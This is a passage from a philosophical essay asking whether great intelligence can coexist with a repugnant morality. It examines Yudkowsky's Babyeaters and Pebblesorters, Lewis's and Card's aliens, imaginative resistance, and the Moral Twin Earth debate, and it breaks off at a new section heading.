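An obvious objection to blaming cruelty on a lack of imagination is that cruel people often have plenty of it. Tom Sawyer is the most inventive character in *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, and he uses his inventiveness to torment Jim. One could reply that Tom imagines dungeons and escapes but never what it is like for Jim to have rats bite him in the dark. On this reply, Tom can conceive of many alternatives and still lack the kind of imagination that matters morally.

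The reply doesn't work for Jonathan Edwards, the eighteenth-century American theologian who is Bennett's third example. Edwards was a first-rate philosopher who believed that all human beings deserve endless torment and that God arbitrarily spares some of them. He argued that a punishment should be exactly as bad as the crime, that any crime against an infinitely excellent God is infinitely bad, and that eternal damnation is therefore exactly right. He also described the flames, the smoke and the shrieks of the damned in detail. He said that the saints in heaven will understand how terrible these sufferings are and rejoice at the sight. Bennett considers this morality worse than Himmler's and suspects that ordinary sympathy played only a small part in Edwards's life.

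A follower of Murdoch could say that Edwards wasn't really attending to the damned, because attention is just and loving. That may describe what he lacked well, but it makes love part of the relevant kind of imagination, and love isn't part of general intelligence. If we leave love out of the definition, Edwards and the sadist can have as much imagination as anyone. Their cruelty isn't a failure of intelligence under either definition.

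### What picturing the mother would change

Imagination is most likely to save the boy in the version where the owner thinks of the sale as a kind of apprenticeship. He already believes nobody should break up a family for money. If he pictured the boy's first week two hundred miles away, with no prospect of coming home, he would probably notice how little it resembled his nephew's. The same is true if he has never thought about the mother's feelings.

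If the owner has chosen not to think about them, he doesn't lack the capacity to. Hugh LaFollette, an American philosopher, considers the failure to reflect honestly and often on ourselves the greatest vice. *Ignorance, Humility and Vice*, a sympathetic reply, raises the difficulty that this vice would have to explain itself. People don't examine themselves because they think they don't need to, and they think this because they haven't examined themselves. The owner's case suggests a way out of the circle, since he has a motive for not thinking about the mother, which is that he might lose the mill if he did.

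What people imagine also depends on what they believe. The reply uses an example from Jonathan Quong, in which a government deceives its soldiers so skilfully that they are justified in believing that a village of innocent civilians is a terrorist camp. However vividly the soldiers pictured the villagers, they would picture terrorists. Similarly, an owner who believes that enslaved mothers soon forget their children will picture a mother who is cheerful again within days.

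Picturing the victims can also undermine some false principles, but not all. Owen came to reject the idea that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country. Someone who watches a man choke on gas can see that it isn't sweet. Edwards's doctrine already included the agony of the damned, so picturing it gave him no reason to change his mind. Likewise, an honest look at the mother could shake a slaveholder who defends slavery on the ground that slaves are contented, but it would give no reason for doubt to one who says that her misery doesn't matter.

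The owner who knows that the sale is wrong may have imagined her grief quite accurately. *Ignorance, Humility and Vice* gives everyday examples of people not acting on such knowledge, such as someone who knows she should speak up against abuse but keeps quiet for fear of a neighbour's disapproval. A more vivid picture of the victim might move her to speak up. It might also move the owner to call off the sale if he is already reluctant, but he wouldn't learn from it that the sale is wrong, because he already knows that.

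## Stories about intelligent aliens with other moralities

Philosophers usually describe a villain of sound mind in a few lines, as Gibbard does with Caligula. Science fiction writers have invented whole societies of intelligent aliens with a morality unlike ours, and have given them a biology, a history and a literature. The aliens' starships, poetry or advanced mathematics make their intelligence plain, so readers need something other than stupidity to explain the moral difference.

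Kracher (2006), in *Meta-Humans and Metanoia*, sets two conditions for drawing moral conclusions from a story about aliens. The story must be detailed enough for us to understand the aliens' choices, and the aliens must be possible, or very nearly possible, in our universe. For the first condition, he quotes the philosopher Mary Midgley, who complained that her colleagues say they can imagine a tribe which does such and such "without going to the trouble of actually doing it". For the second, he borrows a parable from the architect Adolf Loos, in which a professor shows a saddler his design for a new saddle and boasts of his imagination, and the saddler replies that he would have that much imagination too if he knew as little about horses.

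Authors also build their own philosophy into their aliens. Kracher's example is Carl Sagan's novel *Contact* (1985), whose aliens are almost all-powerful, perfectly rational and kind. Sagan thought that rationality and kindness went together, so he wrote aliens who had both. The novel is therefore not evidence that intelligence leads to kindness, and stories about clever monsters should be read with the same caution.

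### The Babyeaters

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, published the novella *Three Worlds Collide* on a blog in 2009. He said he wrote it to illustrate points about rational conduct and naturalistic metaethics, which accounts for moral claims as part of the natural world. He also said he wanted a conflict between good and good, because a story about fighting orcs would be too simple.

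In the first instalment, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, a human ship meets a ship of crystalline aliens, who send over most of their library as a friendly gesture. The crew learn from it that these aliens have about a hundred children at a time and eat all but one. The victims are closer to preteens, with full-sized brains, and they talk and beg their parents to stop, although an online summary of the novella describes them as infants who are not yet sentient. An eaten child's brain takes about a month to dissolve, and the child is probably in pain for much of that time.

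The ship's psychologist works out how the practice began. The aliens' ancestors spawned hundreds of young. They took up farming when they were about as clever as chimpanzees, and kept the tribe's children together in pens, but they couldn't grow enough food for all of them. Any parent who put more children in the pen would have more survivors, so nobody had a reason to hold back. Tribes that killed most of the children, and punished parents who hid or favoured their own, raised more healthy adults than other tribes. The emotions that enforced this rule later became the basis of the aliens' honour, friendship and loyalty. Their word for "good" literally means eating children, and their symbol for "wrong" is also their symbol for "mercy".

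By the time of the story, the Babyeaters can alter themselves to have one child each, but they have chosen not to. Eating their babies began as a solution to a food shortage, but they now value it for its own sake, which makes it a final goal. They also love their children, and they think that overcoming this love is the noblest thing a parent can do. Himmler similarly praised his generals for having stayed decent among the corpses.

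Yudkowsky gives the Babyeaters science, probability theory and centuries of peace. They stopped fighting wars when they accepted that a large group could go wrong by reasoning from too little data, without any flaw of character. (They still execute individuals who they think have such a flaw, and in their last war the scientists killed everybody who rejected science.) In most of their science fiction, alien species eat their young as well. The Babyeaters can also imagine aliens who don't, but the few stories in which explorers meet such aliens portray them as monsters who have to be exterminated.

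However, the story doesn't quite hold intelligence constant. One officer thinks the Babyeaters are on average a bit dumber than humans, and the psychologist says they may be even more prone to rationalization. Yudkowsky therefore leaves open whether a much cleverer Babyeater would come to doubt the practice. He also leaves room for dissent, because the children don't share the adults' morality. They run away when the killing begins, before they have developed the instinct to punish rule-breakers. Only one in a hundred survives, and the crew use "Babyeater morality" to mean the morality of these survivors.

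### How the Babyeaters argue for it

When the Babyeaters realize that humans don't eat children, they write a long text, part treatise and part poem, to persuade humans to start. One of its arguments is that a species that has hundreds of children and eats nearly all of them selects among its young more harshly than humans do, so it evolves faster and will survive longer. The Babyeaters think this should convince anyone, since evolution and survival matter everywhere.

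The crew quickly find weaknesses in this argument. Human reproduction already selects among millions of sperm, so humans may not be evolving any more slowly than the Babyeaters. And if the Babyeaters wanted to evolve faster, they could easily use their technology to breed thousands of children each and eat those, but they have never tried it. The psychologist points out that they were eating children millions of years before they knew about evolution.

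The Babyeaters also argue that eating one's own child proves loyalty and sacrifice, which human authorities praise too. They count Adolf Hitler among these authorities because they assume that humans would only put a respected person in charge of a country.

The Babyeaters don't hold their principle because of these arguments, and they would keep it even if somebody refuted every one. So although the arguments are bad, they don't show that the principle comes from a defect in Babyeater thinking, as a moral rationalist might say. The humans also have trouble defending their view. The novelist Peter Watts, who recommended the story in *In Praise of Baby-Eating*, remarked that the crew find it surprisingly hard to say *why* eating babies is wrong. Their leader, Lord Akon, has tried to think of a message that would change the aliens' minds and hasn't found one.

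Yudkowsky assumes here that the two species share no premise that either could use to persuade the other. This is less obvious than the crew suppose, because the Babyeaters love their children, and on Bernard Williams's account that love might give them a reason to spare a child. In the story, they override this love, but Yudkowsky doesn't say whether sound deliberation would always lead them to do so.

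### The Superhappies' offer

A third ship then arrives, carrying a species that calls itself something like the Super Happy People. They store memories in the same medium as genes, so they communicate thoughts and feelings through sex. They are technologically far ahead of the humans and probably think much faster. They have abolished pain among themselves, and most of their crew collapse in distress when they learn what happens to the Babyeater children.

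The Superhappies are also horrified by human beings, who still let their children suffer bodily pain, embarrassment and heartbreak. To them, Akon's reasons for keeping such suffering sound much as the Babyeaters' reasons sound to him. Yet the Superhappies don't value their sympathy as a humane person might. They say that if they met a suffering species they couldn't repair, they would alter themselves to stop sharing its pain, keeping only an urge to relieve it.

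Of the three species, the most intelligent is the most opposed to suffering, and the one that may be the least intelligent tolerates it most. A rationalist could easily read the plot as showing that intelligence leads to compassion. This is the opposite of the lesson Yudkowsky intended, and he traces each species' values to its biology.

His humans have changed as well. They have legalized non-consensual sex, which horrifies people old enough to remember the twenty-first century. Nothing in the story suggests that they became less intelligent.

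The Superhappies propose that all three species alter their own minds:

- The Babyeaters would go on eating their young, but only at a stage before the young are conscious.
- Humans would give up pain, embarrassment and romantic misery, and would also come to want to eat unconscious infants.
- The Superhappies would do the same with infants of their own, and would acquire a sense of humour, a taste for more complicated pleasures and an ability to make art that humans enjoy.

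The Babyeaters refuse, and the Superhappies destroy their ship. They intend to go ahead with all three species anyway.

Readers complained that the terms were lopsided. One pointed out that the Superhappies made an offer they liked but knew the Babyeaters would reject, when fair bargaining would have meant raising it until the Babyeaters could accept. The offer also treats moral differences like conflicting interests that can be settled by trade. If one species had found the moral truth, this would be as strange as settling a disagreement about a sum by averaging the answers. Michael Smith hoped for convergence through deliberation, but these species would converge only by altering their own brains.

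Some readers thought Yudkowsky had made the Superhappies too attractive for his purpose. *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis*, a page on the fan-written wiki All The Tropes, argues that the usual objection to a life of engineered bliss does not apply to them. That objection is that such a life would leave no room for friendship, creation or discovery, but the Superhappies have friends, make new things and explore the stars.

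### The two endings

Yudkowsky wrote two endings and told readers that the second would count as the true one only if someone thought of its solution before he posted the first. In the first ending, Akon accepts the offer, and humanity waits for the Superhappies to come and change it.

In the second, the Ship's Confessor, an officer who guards the crew's sanity and is forbidden to take command, stuns Akon. He explains that Akon was perfectly sane but was honest and would have kept his word. The crew then fly back to Huygens, a human system of fifteen billion people, and make its star explode to close the only known route between the aliens and Earth. The planet has three hours and forty-one minutes to evacuate, which isn't enough to save even a tenth of its children. The crew had wept over the Babyeaters' children, but they kill billions of humans so that the rest of humanity will still be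 able to feel unhappy at times.

In both endings, the humans understand their situation. They choose differently because they give different weights to a promise, to the lives at Huygens and to remaining human. The Confessor's job in Yudkowsky's future is based on the same division between reason and the passions that Hume made. When the crew are debating war with the Babyeaters, the Confessor says that he is responsible for sanity, not morality, and that if avoiding genocide isn't among their highest values, they may well end up sacrificing it.

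Yudkowsky doesn't say which ending is better. Several readers said they would have taken the Superhappies' deal, and he answered that he had made these aliens as nice as they could be while remaining irrevocably opposed to human values.

### The Pebblesorters

A year earlier, Yudkowsky wrote a shorter parable, *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008). The Pebblesorters care above all about making correct heaps of pebbles and scattering incorrect ones. They all agree that a heap of 7 is correct and a heap of 8 is not, but none of them can say what makes a heap correct. They have philosophers of the subject and fight wars over it. One war, over heaps of 1,957, ends when a philosopher sets out a heap of 103 pebbles beside a heap of 19. Even the side that had been building heaps of 1,957 reluctantly agrees to stop, although nobody can explain why the demonstration is convincing.

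The reader can see that a heap is correct if it contains a prime number of pebbles. A heap of 1,957 is incorrect because 1,957 = 19 × 103, while a heap of 1,951 would have been correct whatever either army believed. So the Pebblesorters can make mistakes about which heaps are correct, and they can discover those mistakes by argument.

The Pebblesorters seem better off in this respect than the Babyeaters, whose arguments never settle anything. Intelligence helps a Pebblesorter find out which heaps are correct. A human mathematician could do it faster than any of them, but would feel no urge to scatter a heap of 8. Yudkowsky aimed the parable at people who expect any sufficiently intelligent machine to be moral. Some of his Pebblesorters are confident that a clever enough artificial mind would build only correct heaps, because they think it would be absurd for anything so clever to build a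 heap of 8.

The parable fits the orthogonality thesis, but it works partly because Yudkowsky chose a standard that is easy not to care about, since arranging pebbles one way or another hurts no one. If the Pebblesorters had tracked which actions hurt somebody, it would be harder to treat the mathematician's indifference as a matter of taste.

### Lewis's unfallen Martians

In C. S. Lewis's *Out of the Silent Planet* (1938), the aliens are morally better than the humans. Two men kidnap a Cambridge philologist called Ransom and take him to Mars. Three intelligent species live there peacefully, one devoted to poetry, one to learning and one to craftsmanship. All of them obey the Oyarsa, a spirit who rules the planet on God's behalf. They have so little experience of evil that their nearest word for it is "bent". When Ransom describes human wars and slavery to the learned species, one of its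 members suggests that everybody on Earth wants to be a little Oyarsa himself.

Lewis said in a letter that Olaf Stapledon's *Last and First Men* and an essay by the biologist J. B. S. Haldane had spurred him to write the book. Both took space travel seriously and seemed to him to have a desperately immoral outlook. He gave that outlook to Weston, one of the kidnappers and the brilliant physicist who built the spaceship. Weston tells the Oyarsa that mankind has the right to take Malacandra, and then planet after planet, so that the species can live for ever. Ransom has to translate this into the Malacandrans' plain language, and Weston's grand phrases for conquest become descriptions of killing people and taking their things.

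The Oyarsa replies that all rational creatures know certain laws, such as pity, fair dealing and the love of one's kind. Weston has kept only the last, which is one of the lesser ones, and made it override all the others. So Lewis also thinks that a great intelligence can serve a repugnant principle, although he disagrees with Yudkowsky about almost everything else. In Lewis's story there is one moral law, all minds can know it, and Weston has talked himself out of most of it. The translation scene suggests that he did so because he is clever enough to find impressive words, which hide from him what he is proposing to do.

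Kracher admires the novel and its sequel *Perelandra* (1943) as stories, but argues that they fail as moral parables because the aliens couldn't have evolved. Lewis traces human wickedness partly to an "itch for repetition", the wish to have a pleasure again simply because it was pleasant. In *Perelandra*, Ransom eats a delicious fruit and feels that it would be wrong to eat another when he is no longer hungry. The Malacandrans are free from this itch. They don't overuse their planet's dwindling resources, and they have no more children than they can feed. Kracher objects that natural selection requires more offspring than the environment can support, and that it favours creatures that hoard, as squirrels do. He adds that intelligence evolved slowly, so it couldn't have suddenly removed these tendencies. He concludes that Lewis was wrong to believe that the inclination to excess came into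 an innocent nature from outside.

This seems right about how such creatures would begin, but it is less decisive about how they might end up, since people in many countries now have fewer children than they could feed. It also doesn't address Lewis's other claim, that all rational creatures can know one moral law. Creatures with greedy instincts could know such a law and find it hard to keep.

### Card's forest people

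In Orson Scott Card's *Speaker for the Dead* (1986), human colonists on the planet Lusitania live beside the pequeninos, a small forest people. Early in the novel, the pequeninos cut open Pipo, a researcher who has studied them for years and considers them friends, and lay his organs out around him while he is still alive. Years later, they do the same to his son.

The reason is that when one pequenino cuts another open in this way, a tree grows from the body, and the victim lives on as that tree, able to think and father children. This is the greatest honour they can give, and their custom required one of the two friends to give it to the other. Pipo refused to cut up his friend, so his friend cut him up, believing that humans became trees too. Human law forbade researchers to tell the pequeninos much about human life, which made the mistake harder to discover. When the hero, Ender Wiggin,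 explains that humans simply die, the killers are appalled at what they have done.

Ender's job is to speak for the dead, which means telling the truth about a person's life, including how their actions made sense to them. Card said the idea grew out of his dislike of funerals that make the dead person seem better than they were. Ender has his own reason to want such truthfulness, because in the earlier novel *Ender's Game* he wiped out almost all of another intelligent species, which had attacked humans without realizing that each human was a separate person.

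In *Moral Status and Moral Agency in Science Fiction*, on the American Philosophical Association's blog, the philosopher James Okapal discusses the novel's ranks of foreigner. A *raman* is a stranger of another species whom we recognize as human, in the sense of a fellow person. A *varelse* is a true alien, with whom no conversation is possible. According to the novel's epigraph, the difference lies in the creature judging, and calling a species raman shows that *we* have reached moral maturity. Okapal thinks this reverses Kant's order, in which a being must have agency before we owe it anything.

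Yet ordinary factual discovery is a large part of the plot. Goodwill leads Ender to ask the right questions, but the colonists couldn't have understood the killings without learning about the trees, however willing they were to see the pequeninos as people.

### What would change their minds

In all these stories, intelligent creatures do something that looks monstrous to somebody, but the causes differ. One way to tell the causes apart is to ask what would make the creatures stop.

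In Orson Scott Card's novel *Speaker for the Dead*, the alien pequeninos cut up human friends because they think it does them good, as it does a pequenino, who then lives on as a tree. They stop when they learn that it simply kills humans. Both species think that one should do good to one's friends. The pequeninos' mistake is about human bodies, and ordinary intelligence is well suited to correcting it.

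Weston already has the facts, so more intelligence might only improve his speeches. Lewis thinks Weston could still recognize the wider moral law, since he keeps a distorted piece of it, but he would have to want to.

The Babyeaters also have the facts, including how much their children suffer, and Yudkowsky gives them no forgotten law to return to. The crew can bargain with them, coerce them or leave them alone. (Whether the Babyeaters are mistaken about morality, or are talking about something other than morality, is a further question.)

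The estate owner could be like any of these. If he believes that enslaved mothers forget their children within a week, he is like the pequeninos, and someone could show him he is wrong. If he has enlarged his duty to his own family until no one else counts, he is more like Weston. If he knows all about the mother's grief and thinks a gentleman has a duty to master his pity for her, he has something in common with the Babyeaters.

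### What readers disputed

A reader called Carl argued that the Babyeaters could not plausibly have evolved. In his example, a tribe puts 90 per cent of its effort into spawning and 10 per cent into growing food, and it produces 5,000 young but can feed only 30. If food rises in line with effort, a tribe that put 20 per cent into food could feed 60 and would still have more than 4,000 young to choose from. He concluded that a tribe that punished its members for growing too little food would do far better than one that punished mercy, and that the mass killing would shrink away.

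Yudkowsky replied that infants might take very few resources to produce compared with what they eat later, and that evolution often misses improvements that look simple. He also admitted that he needed baby-eating aliens and had invented the explanation afterwards. Carl objected that such an unlikely species makes a poor warning about the moralities that might really evolve, and that a species based on some animal on Earth would be more convincing. Yudkowsky may have given his aliens too many children, and Kracher made a similar criticism of Lewis, whose aliens have too few for natural selection to work on.

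Readers of *In Praise of Baby-Eating* argued about whether the Babyeaters are wrong. One said they are, because they can't consider their practice objectively and because the suffering far outweighs the benefits. Another answered that the severity of suffering depends on what a person expects. Two bowls of rice a day would delight a starving man but distress Bill Gates, so this reader thought it dangerous to treat human standards as universal. The first reader replied that he meant the suffering as the victims experience it, and that the children who die are 99 per cent of the species. This is a good reply, because the children's suffering doesn't depend on a human idea of what is normal.

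Another reader in the same discussion doubted that the crew understood the Babyeaters. They rely on a translation program that reports 70 per cent confidence and turns the aliens' greetings into nonsense. For all they know, he said, the Babyeaters believe that every child they eat goes straight to heaven. If so, the story would be closer to Card's, and the conflict would rest on a disputed fact. Yudkowsky's text doesn't support this, since the Babyeaters send a treatise defending the practice and the crew find no such belief in it. But the objection shows how much a reader has to take on trust before calling any difference purely one of values.

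Readers also found the humans too eager to interfere. Within a day of learning about the Babyeaters, the ship's pilot wants to raise an army and rescue the children, and several of the crew agree with him. One reader said that real people would express extreme indignation and then do nothing, and that the wars people claim to fight for morality usually have economic or political motives. Another disagreed, pointing to the long history of violent conflict over religion and ideology. A third noted that countries that abhor female genital cutting don't invade the places where people practise it.

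The sceptics are probably right about the speed. Yudkowsky has the pilot quote Thomas Clarkson, who began campaigning against the slave trade in 1785, but Parliament didn't abolish the British trade until 1807, and British colonies kept slavery for decades after that. The Confessor raises much the same objection when he tells the pilot to sit down and keep thinking, because the pilot hasn't said what he would do with the Babyeaters after beating them. In the end, it is the Superhappies who attack the Babyeaters. The humans never do, and they kill only other humans.

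## What such stories can and cannot prove

In Yudkowsky's *Three Worlds Collide*, the Babyeaters are clever creatures who eat nearly all of their own children. The story is good evidence that clever creatures with a repugnant morality are conceivable, weaker evidence that they are possible, and hardly any evidence that they are likely.

### Conceivable, possible, likely

Something is conceivable, roughly, if we can describe it in detail without noticing a contradiction, but it may still be impossible. A novelist in 1950 could have written about a student who finds a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem, and readers would have followed the plot. Andrew Wiles's proof, published in 1995, showed that no counterexample exists, so the novel would have described something that couldn't happen in any world. A moral rationalist can likewise argue that a story about a species that reasons perfectly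 and eats its children may contain a contradiction nobody has found yet.

Imagination is still some guide to what is possible. In *Philosophical Knowledge and Knowledge of Counterfactuals*, Williamson applies his account of everyday imagining to possibility, holding that something is possible unless a contradiction would follow if it were so. To test whether the Babyeaters are possible, we suppose that they exist, add what we know about biology and minds, and check for a contradiction. But finding none is weak evidence that they are possible if we would probably have missed one. Readers know a good deal about food and child-rearing, so they had a fair chance of spotting a flaw in the aliens' biology, and some thought they had found one. They are much less likely to spot a conflict between perfect reasoning and cruelty, since philosophers have looked for one for centuries and still disagree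 about whether it exists.

The opposite feeling, that nothing so clever could do anything so vile, isn't reliable either. In *The psychological representation of modality*, Phillips and Knobe discuss studies in which judgements about physical law, morality and probability often affected people's thinking in exactly the same way. They suggest that people use all three to decide what is possible. So someone who finds the Babyeaters impossible may only be reacting to how horrible they are.

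A detailed story tends to seem more probable than a bare one, although adding details can only make it less so. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would both invade Poland and break off relations with the United States that year. The second group gave higher estimates, although its scenario couldn't happen unless the first one did. If the Babyeaters' morality depended on ten independent accidents, each with an 80 per cent chance, the chance of all ten would be about 11 per cent.

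This doesn't show that clever monsters are rare. A species might come to hold a repugnant morality in thousands of ways, and even if each is improbable, it might be quite likely that at least one of them will occur. But we can't learn how many ways there are from a story about one of them.

The novelist Brian Aldiss thought that his colleagues had come to take aliens for granted. His *Kepler's Error* (1996) compares them to polar bears who conclude that polar bears populate the whole globe, because they are the cleverest animals in the only territory they know. Johannes Kepler made this kind of mistake in the seventeenth century, when he assumed that the Moon had air because the Earth does, and described giant creatures roaming it. Bassett, in *Aldiss's Error*, replies that novelists don't claim to have discovered aliens, and invent them to examine human beings. That is a good defence of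 the novels, but it implies that they aren't evidence about how often intelligence and cruelty go together.

### Readers who won't play along

Readers who accept that the aliens have crystalline bodies and travel between stars may still refuse to accept that they are *right* to eat their children. Philosophers call this reluctance or inability to accept a story's repugnant moral claims "imaginative resistance."

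In his essay "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757), Hume wrote that he could enjoy old poems in which princesses fetch water from the spring, and could overlook a poet's mistaken theories. But when a poet described vicious conduct without any sign of blame, he wrote, "I cannot, nor is it proper I should, enter into such sentiments". He seems to claim both that he is unable to enter into them and that he ought not to. Since the 1990s, philosophers have argued about whether readers are unable or unwilling to imagine such things.

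The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imaginative Resistance* traces the modern debate to two 1994 articles. Richard Moran, who coined the term, imagined a version of *Macbeth* in which the murder of Duncan is unfortunate only because it spoils Macbeth's sleep. Kendall Walton discussed a story in which Giselda does the right thing in killing her baby because it is a girl. Walton suspected that readers can't imagine this, and that an author who can put dragons into a story still can't change what makes a killing wrong there. His reason was that whether an act is wrong depends on what kind of act it is, and he doubted that we can fully understand what it would be like for this dependence to work differently.

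Tamar Szabó Gendler replied in 2000 that people can imagine even contradictions. In her story *The Tower of Goldbach*, 12 both is and isn't the sum of 5 and 7, and readers can follow it by attending to one part at a time. So impossibility can't be what stops them from imagining that Giselda's act is right. Gendler thought that they *won't* imagine it, because people learn about the real world from realistic fiction, such as the symptoms of a disease, and they suspect that the writer wants them to learn that killing girls is acceptable. So they treat the verdict as something that only the narrator believes.

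In *Morality, Fiction, and Possibility* (2004), Brian Weatherson agrees with Gendler that impossibility can't fully explain why readers resist some claims in fiction. But he thinks our special attitudes to morality can't fully explain it either, because readers also resist claims that have nothing to do with morality. In one of his stories, a driver, Craig, shoots a couple who are holding up traffic by arguing in the fast lane, and the last line says that he did the right thing. In another, the narrator says that an object just like a common knife is a television. Weatherson argues that whether an act is right and whether an object is a television are both higher-level facts that depend on more basic ones. Once an author has settled the basic facts, he can't add a higher-level claim that they don't support.

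If readers refuse to imagine that infanticide is right in a story, their resistance shows that they are careful about what they learn from books. If they are unable to imagine it, this may show that they think of infanticide as wrong in every world they can imagine. A moral realist would welcome that finding, but an expressivist could explain it just as well. Readers bring their own attitudes to a story, and if "wrong" expresses an attitude, the narrator can't change what they express by it.

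### Believing it right and its being right

In *Imaginative Resistance*, Misselhorn distinguishes a world where people hold different moral beliefs from one where different things are good. Readers have little trouble imagining the first.

In *Empirically Investigating Imaginative Resistance*, Liao, Strohminger and Sripada (2014) gave 30 American adults two very short stories with almost the same plot. One was presented as coming from a police drama set in Texas in 2010. In a time of darkness, a preacher announces that God wants the youngest girl sacrificed to bring back the light, and a woman called Mary reluctantly hands over her newborn daughter. The other was presented as an Aztec creation myth, in which a high priest asks for the youngest girl to renew the sun, and the mother is called Ixchel. Each participant rated two statements about each story from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly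 agree).

| Statement | Police drama | Aztec myth |
|---|---|---|
| The mother believed she did the right thing | 5.60 | 5.93 |
| In the world of the story, she did the right thing | 3.03 | 4.17 |

Participants readily accepted that both mothers believed they were doing right. They mostly rejected the claim that Mary *did* right, but were significantly more willing to accept that Ixchel did. Liao and colleagues conclude that resistance is real but depends on genre, since people expect different things from myths.

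I doubt that the participants accepted a different morality in the myth. An average of 4.17 is barely above the midpoint of the scale, and answers varied so much that 30 people could easily have produced it by chance if the true average were 4. Also, in a creation myth the sacrifice may really bring back the sun. Someone who thinks it would be right to kill one child to save everyone from endless darkness could approve of Ixchel without changing any moral principle. Whether the sacrifice was right would then depend on a fact about the world, as with the pequeninos' friendly killings in Card's novel.

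The contrast between belief and truth is better established. *Emotion in imaginative resistance* (2021) reports three studies with a total of 553 participants. In the first, people resisted the idea that harmful actions could be acceptable in the world of a story, whatever its author claimed, but not the idea that the person doing the harm believed it acceptable. In the later studies, people who felt worse when they imagined the harm resisted most. Individuals differ widely. According to *Empirically investigating imaginative resistance*, a blog post by a researcher in the field, some people say they can imagine anything, while others don't even want to think about such stories. *Morality Tales* (2011), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, argues that the morality we accept in fiction routinely differs from the morality we live by, and rejects the idea that we either refuse a story's deviant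 morality or adopt it as our own.

To show that high intelligence can go with a repugnant principle, Yudkowsky only needs readers to accept that the Babyeaters *believe* it is right to eat children, which hardly anyone disputes. Using such a story to argue for relativism would be harder, because readers would have to accept that eating children is right for the aliens. But readers who finish the novella sure that the Babyeaters are wrong didn't learn this from the story, because they were sure of it beforehand.

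Weatherson's explanation also creates a difficulty for the argument from stories. He thinks readers resist odd verdicts on whether somebody is thinking well, because this too is a higher-level matter. Yudkowsky can give the Babyeaters starships and probability theory, which support the claim that they are good at solving problems, but he can't make their reasoning about children faultless by declaring it so. If moral rationalists are right that reasoning well includes giving weight to other people's suffering, then "they reason perfectly and eat their children" is like "Craig did the right thing", a verdict that the facts of the story don't support. So these stories are more persuasive about general intelligence, which an author can show through what the aliens achieve, than about rationality in the more demanding sense.

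### Moral Twin Earth

Readers who agree that the Babyeaters believe eating children is right may still wonder whether the aliens mean the same thing by "right" as we do. The American philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons raised this question in the early 1990s with a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth.

They adapted it from Hilary Putnam, who in 1975 imagined a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its lakes is another compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. The inhabitants call it "water". When they say that water is XYZ and we say that it is H₂O, we aren't disagreeing, because their word refers to a different liquid. Some moral realists, notably Richard Boyd, thought that moral words refer in a similar way. On Boyd's theory, "good" refers to the natural property that causally regulates how we use the word, much as H₂O regulates our use of "water".

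Horgan and Timmons argued against this theory roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that the property regulating our use of "right" turns out to be producing the best consequences for everyone.
2. The people of Moral Twin Earth also have a word "right". They use it as we do, to decide how to act and to praise and blame one another, and they give it great weight in their decisions.
3. Their use tracks a different property, which is keeping to certain duties even when breaking them would have better results. (Horgan and Timmons suggest that these people feel guilt more readily than we do, and sympathy less.)
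4. If Boyd's theory is correct, "right" refers to one property here and another there.
5. So if we say that it is right to kill one innocent person to save five, and they say that it isn't, both statements can be true, and we aren't disagreeing.
6. But we plainly *are* disagreeing with them about what is right.
7. So Boyd's theory is mistaken about moral words.

R. M. Hare had used a similar case in *The Language of Morals* (1952). A missionary on a cannibal island learns the local word for "good" and finds that the cannibals apply it to people who collect more scalps than average. He keeps his translation because the cannibals use the word to commend people, as he uses "good," even though they commend different people.

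The weak step is the sixth, which relies on intuition. Janice Dowell has argued that our intuitions about it count for little, because speaking English competently doesn't make anyone an authority on what the words of an imaginary language mean. David Plunkett and Tim Sundell accept that the two peoples disagree, but deny that this shows they mean the same thing. People can disagree about what to do, or about how to use a word, without contradicting each other's beliefs. Two friends planning dinner disagree if one wants to go out and the other wants to stay at home, although neither has said anything false.

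### What the Babyeaters are talking about

Yudkowsky's own theory of ethics has the consequence that Horgan and Timmons object to. In *The Meaning of Right* and other essays of 2008, he proposed that when humans ask what is right, they are asking about a specific, very complicated standard that includes life, happiness, fairness, freedom and much else. On his view, the standard doesn't change if our desires do. If a pill made everybody enjoy murder, murder would still be wrong, and people would just have stopped caring. The Babyeaters' word translated as "good" refers to a different standard, which requires eating children. His Pebblesorters, who value prime-numbered heaps of pebbles, likewise have a standard of their own.

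On this account, the Babyeaters make no moral mistake because they aren't talking about morality. A human and a Babyeater who understood each other perfectly could agree on every statement. Both would accept that eating children is wrong in the human sense and that it meets the Babyeater standard, but they would still fight over the children.

The obvious objection is that Yudkowsky has turned a real disagreement into a mere difference of subject. The Babyeaters use their word as "good" is used on Moral Twin Earth. They praise and punish with it, and in their treatise they urge humans to live by it too. If the treatise is only about what the Babyeater standard requires, the humans can agree with most of it, and it is unclear why the Babyeaters sent it. The human crew read it as an attempt to show that humans are living wrongly, which seems more natural.

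Yudkowsky can reply as Plunkett and Sundell would. The treatise tries to change what humans care about, so the two sides disagree about what to do, even if there is no question with a true answer that both are asking. I think this reply explains the quarrel, but not why the crew want to say that the Babyeaters have got something *wrong*. To agree with the crew, Yudkowsky has to say that the Babyeaters' conduct is wrong even though their beliefs aren't.

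The conclusion about moral failure depends on which reading is correct. If Yudkowsky is right, the Babyeaters have no false moral beliefs, but they live by a principle that we find repugnant and that is in fact wrong. More intelligence wouldn't help, because a smarter Babyeater would better understand what humans mean by "right" but still not care about it.

If the characters in such a story mean the same thing by their moral words as we do, and moral realism is true, they hold a false moral belief despite all their science. They are then a possible example of moral error without low intelligence, although a rationalist will still look for a fault in their reasoning.

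Horgan and Timmons prefer a view closer to expressivism. On that view, we can sincerely call the Babyeaters mistaken, but we have no particular reason to expect that thinking harder would change their minds. For a relativist, only the few Babyeaters who misapply their own code are mistaken by Babyeater standards.

Yudkowsky was reluctant to extend his account to disagreements between humans. He thought people who seem to disagree about morality might sometimes be discussing different things, but he considered this a drastic assumption because it would end the discussion. On his view, the estate owner who sells the boy is probably talking about the same thing as the abolitionist, and can be wrong about it in the ordinary way. If so, the Babyeaters are a poor model for the estate owner. But Yudkowsky's theory leaves unclear how different two people's standards must be before they are talking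 about different things, and a slaveholder's standard could be very different from an abolitionist's.

### Authors who choose their premises

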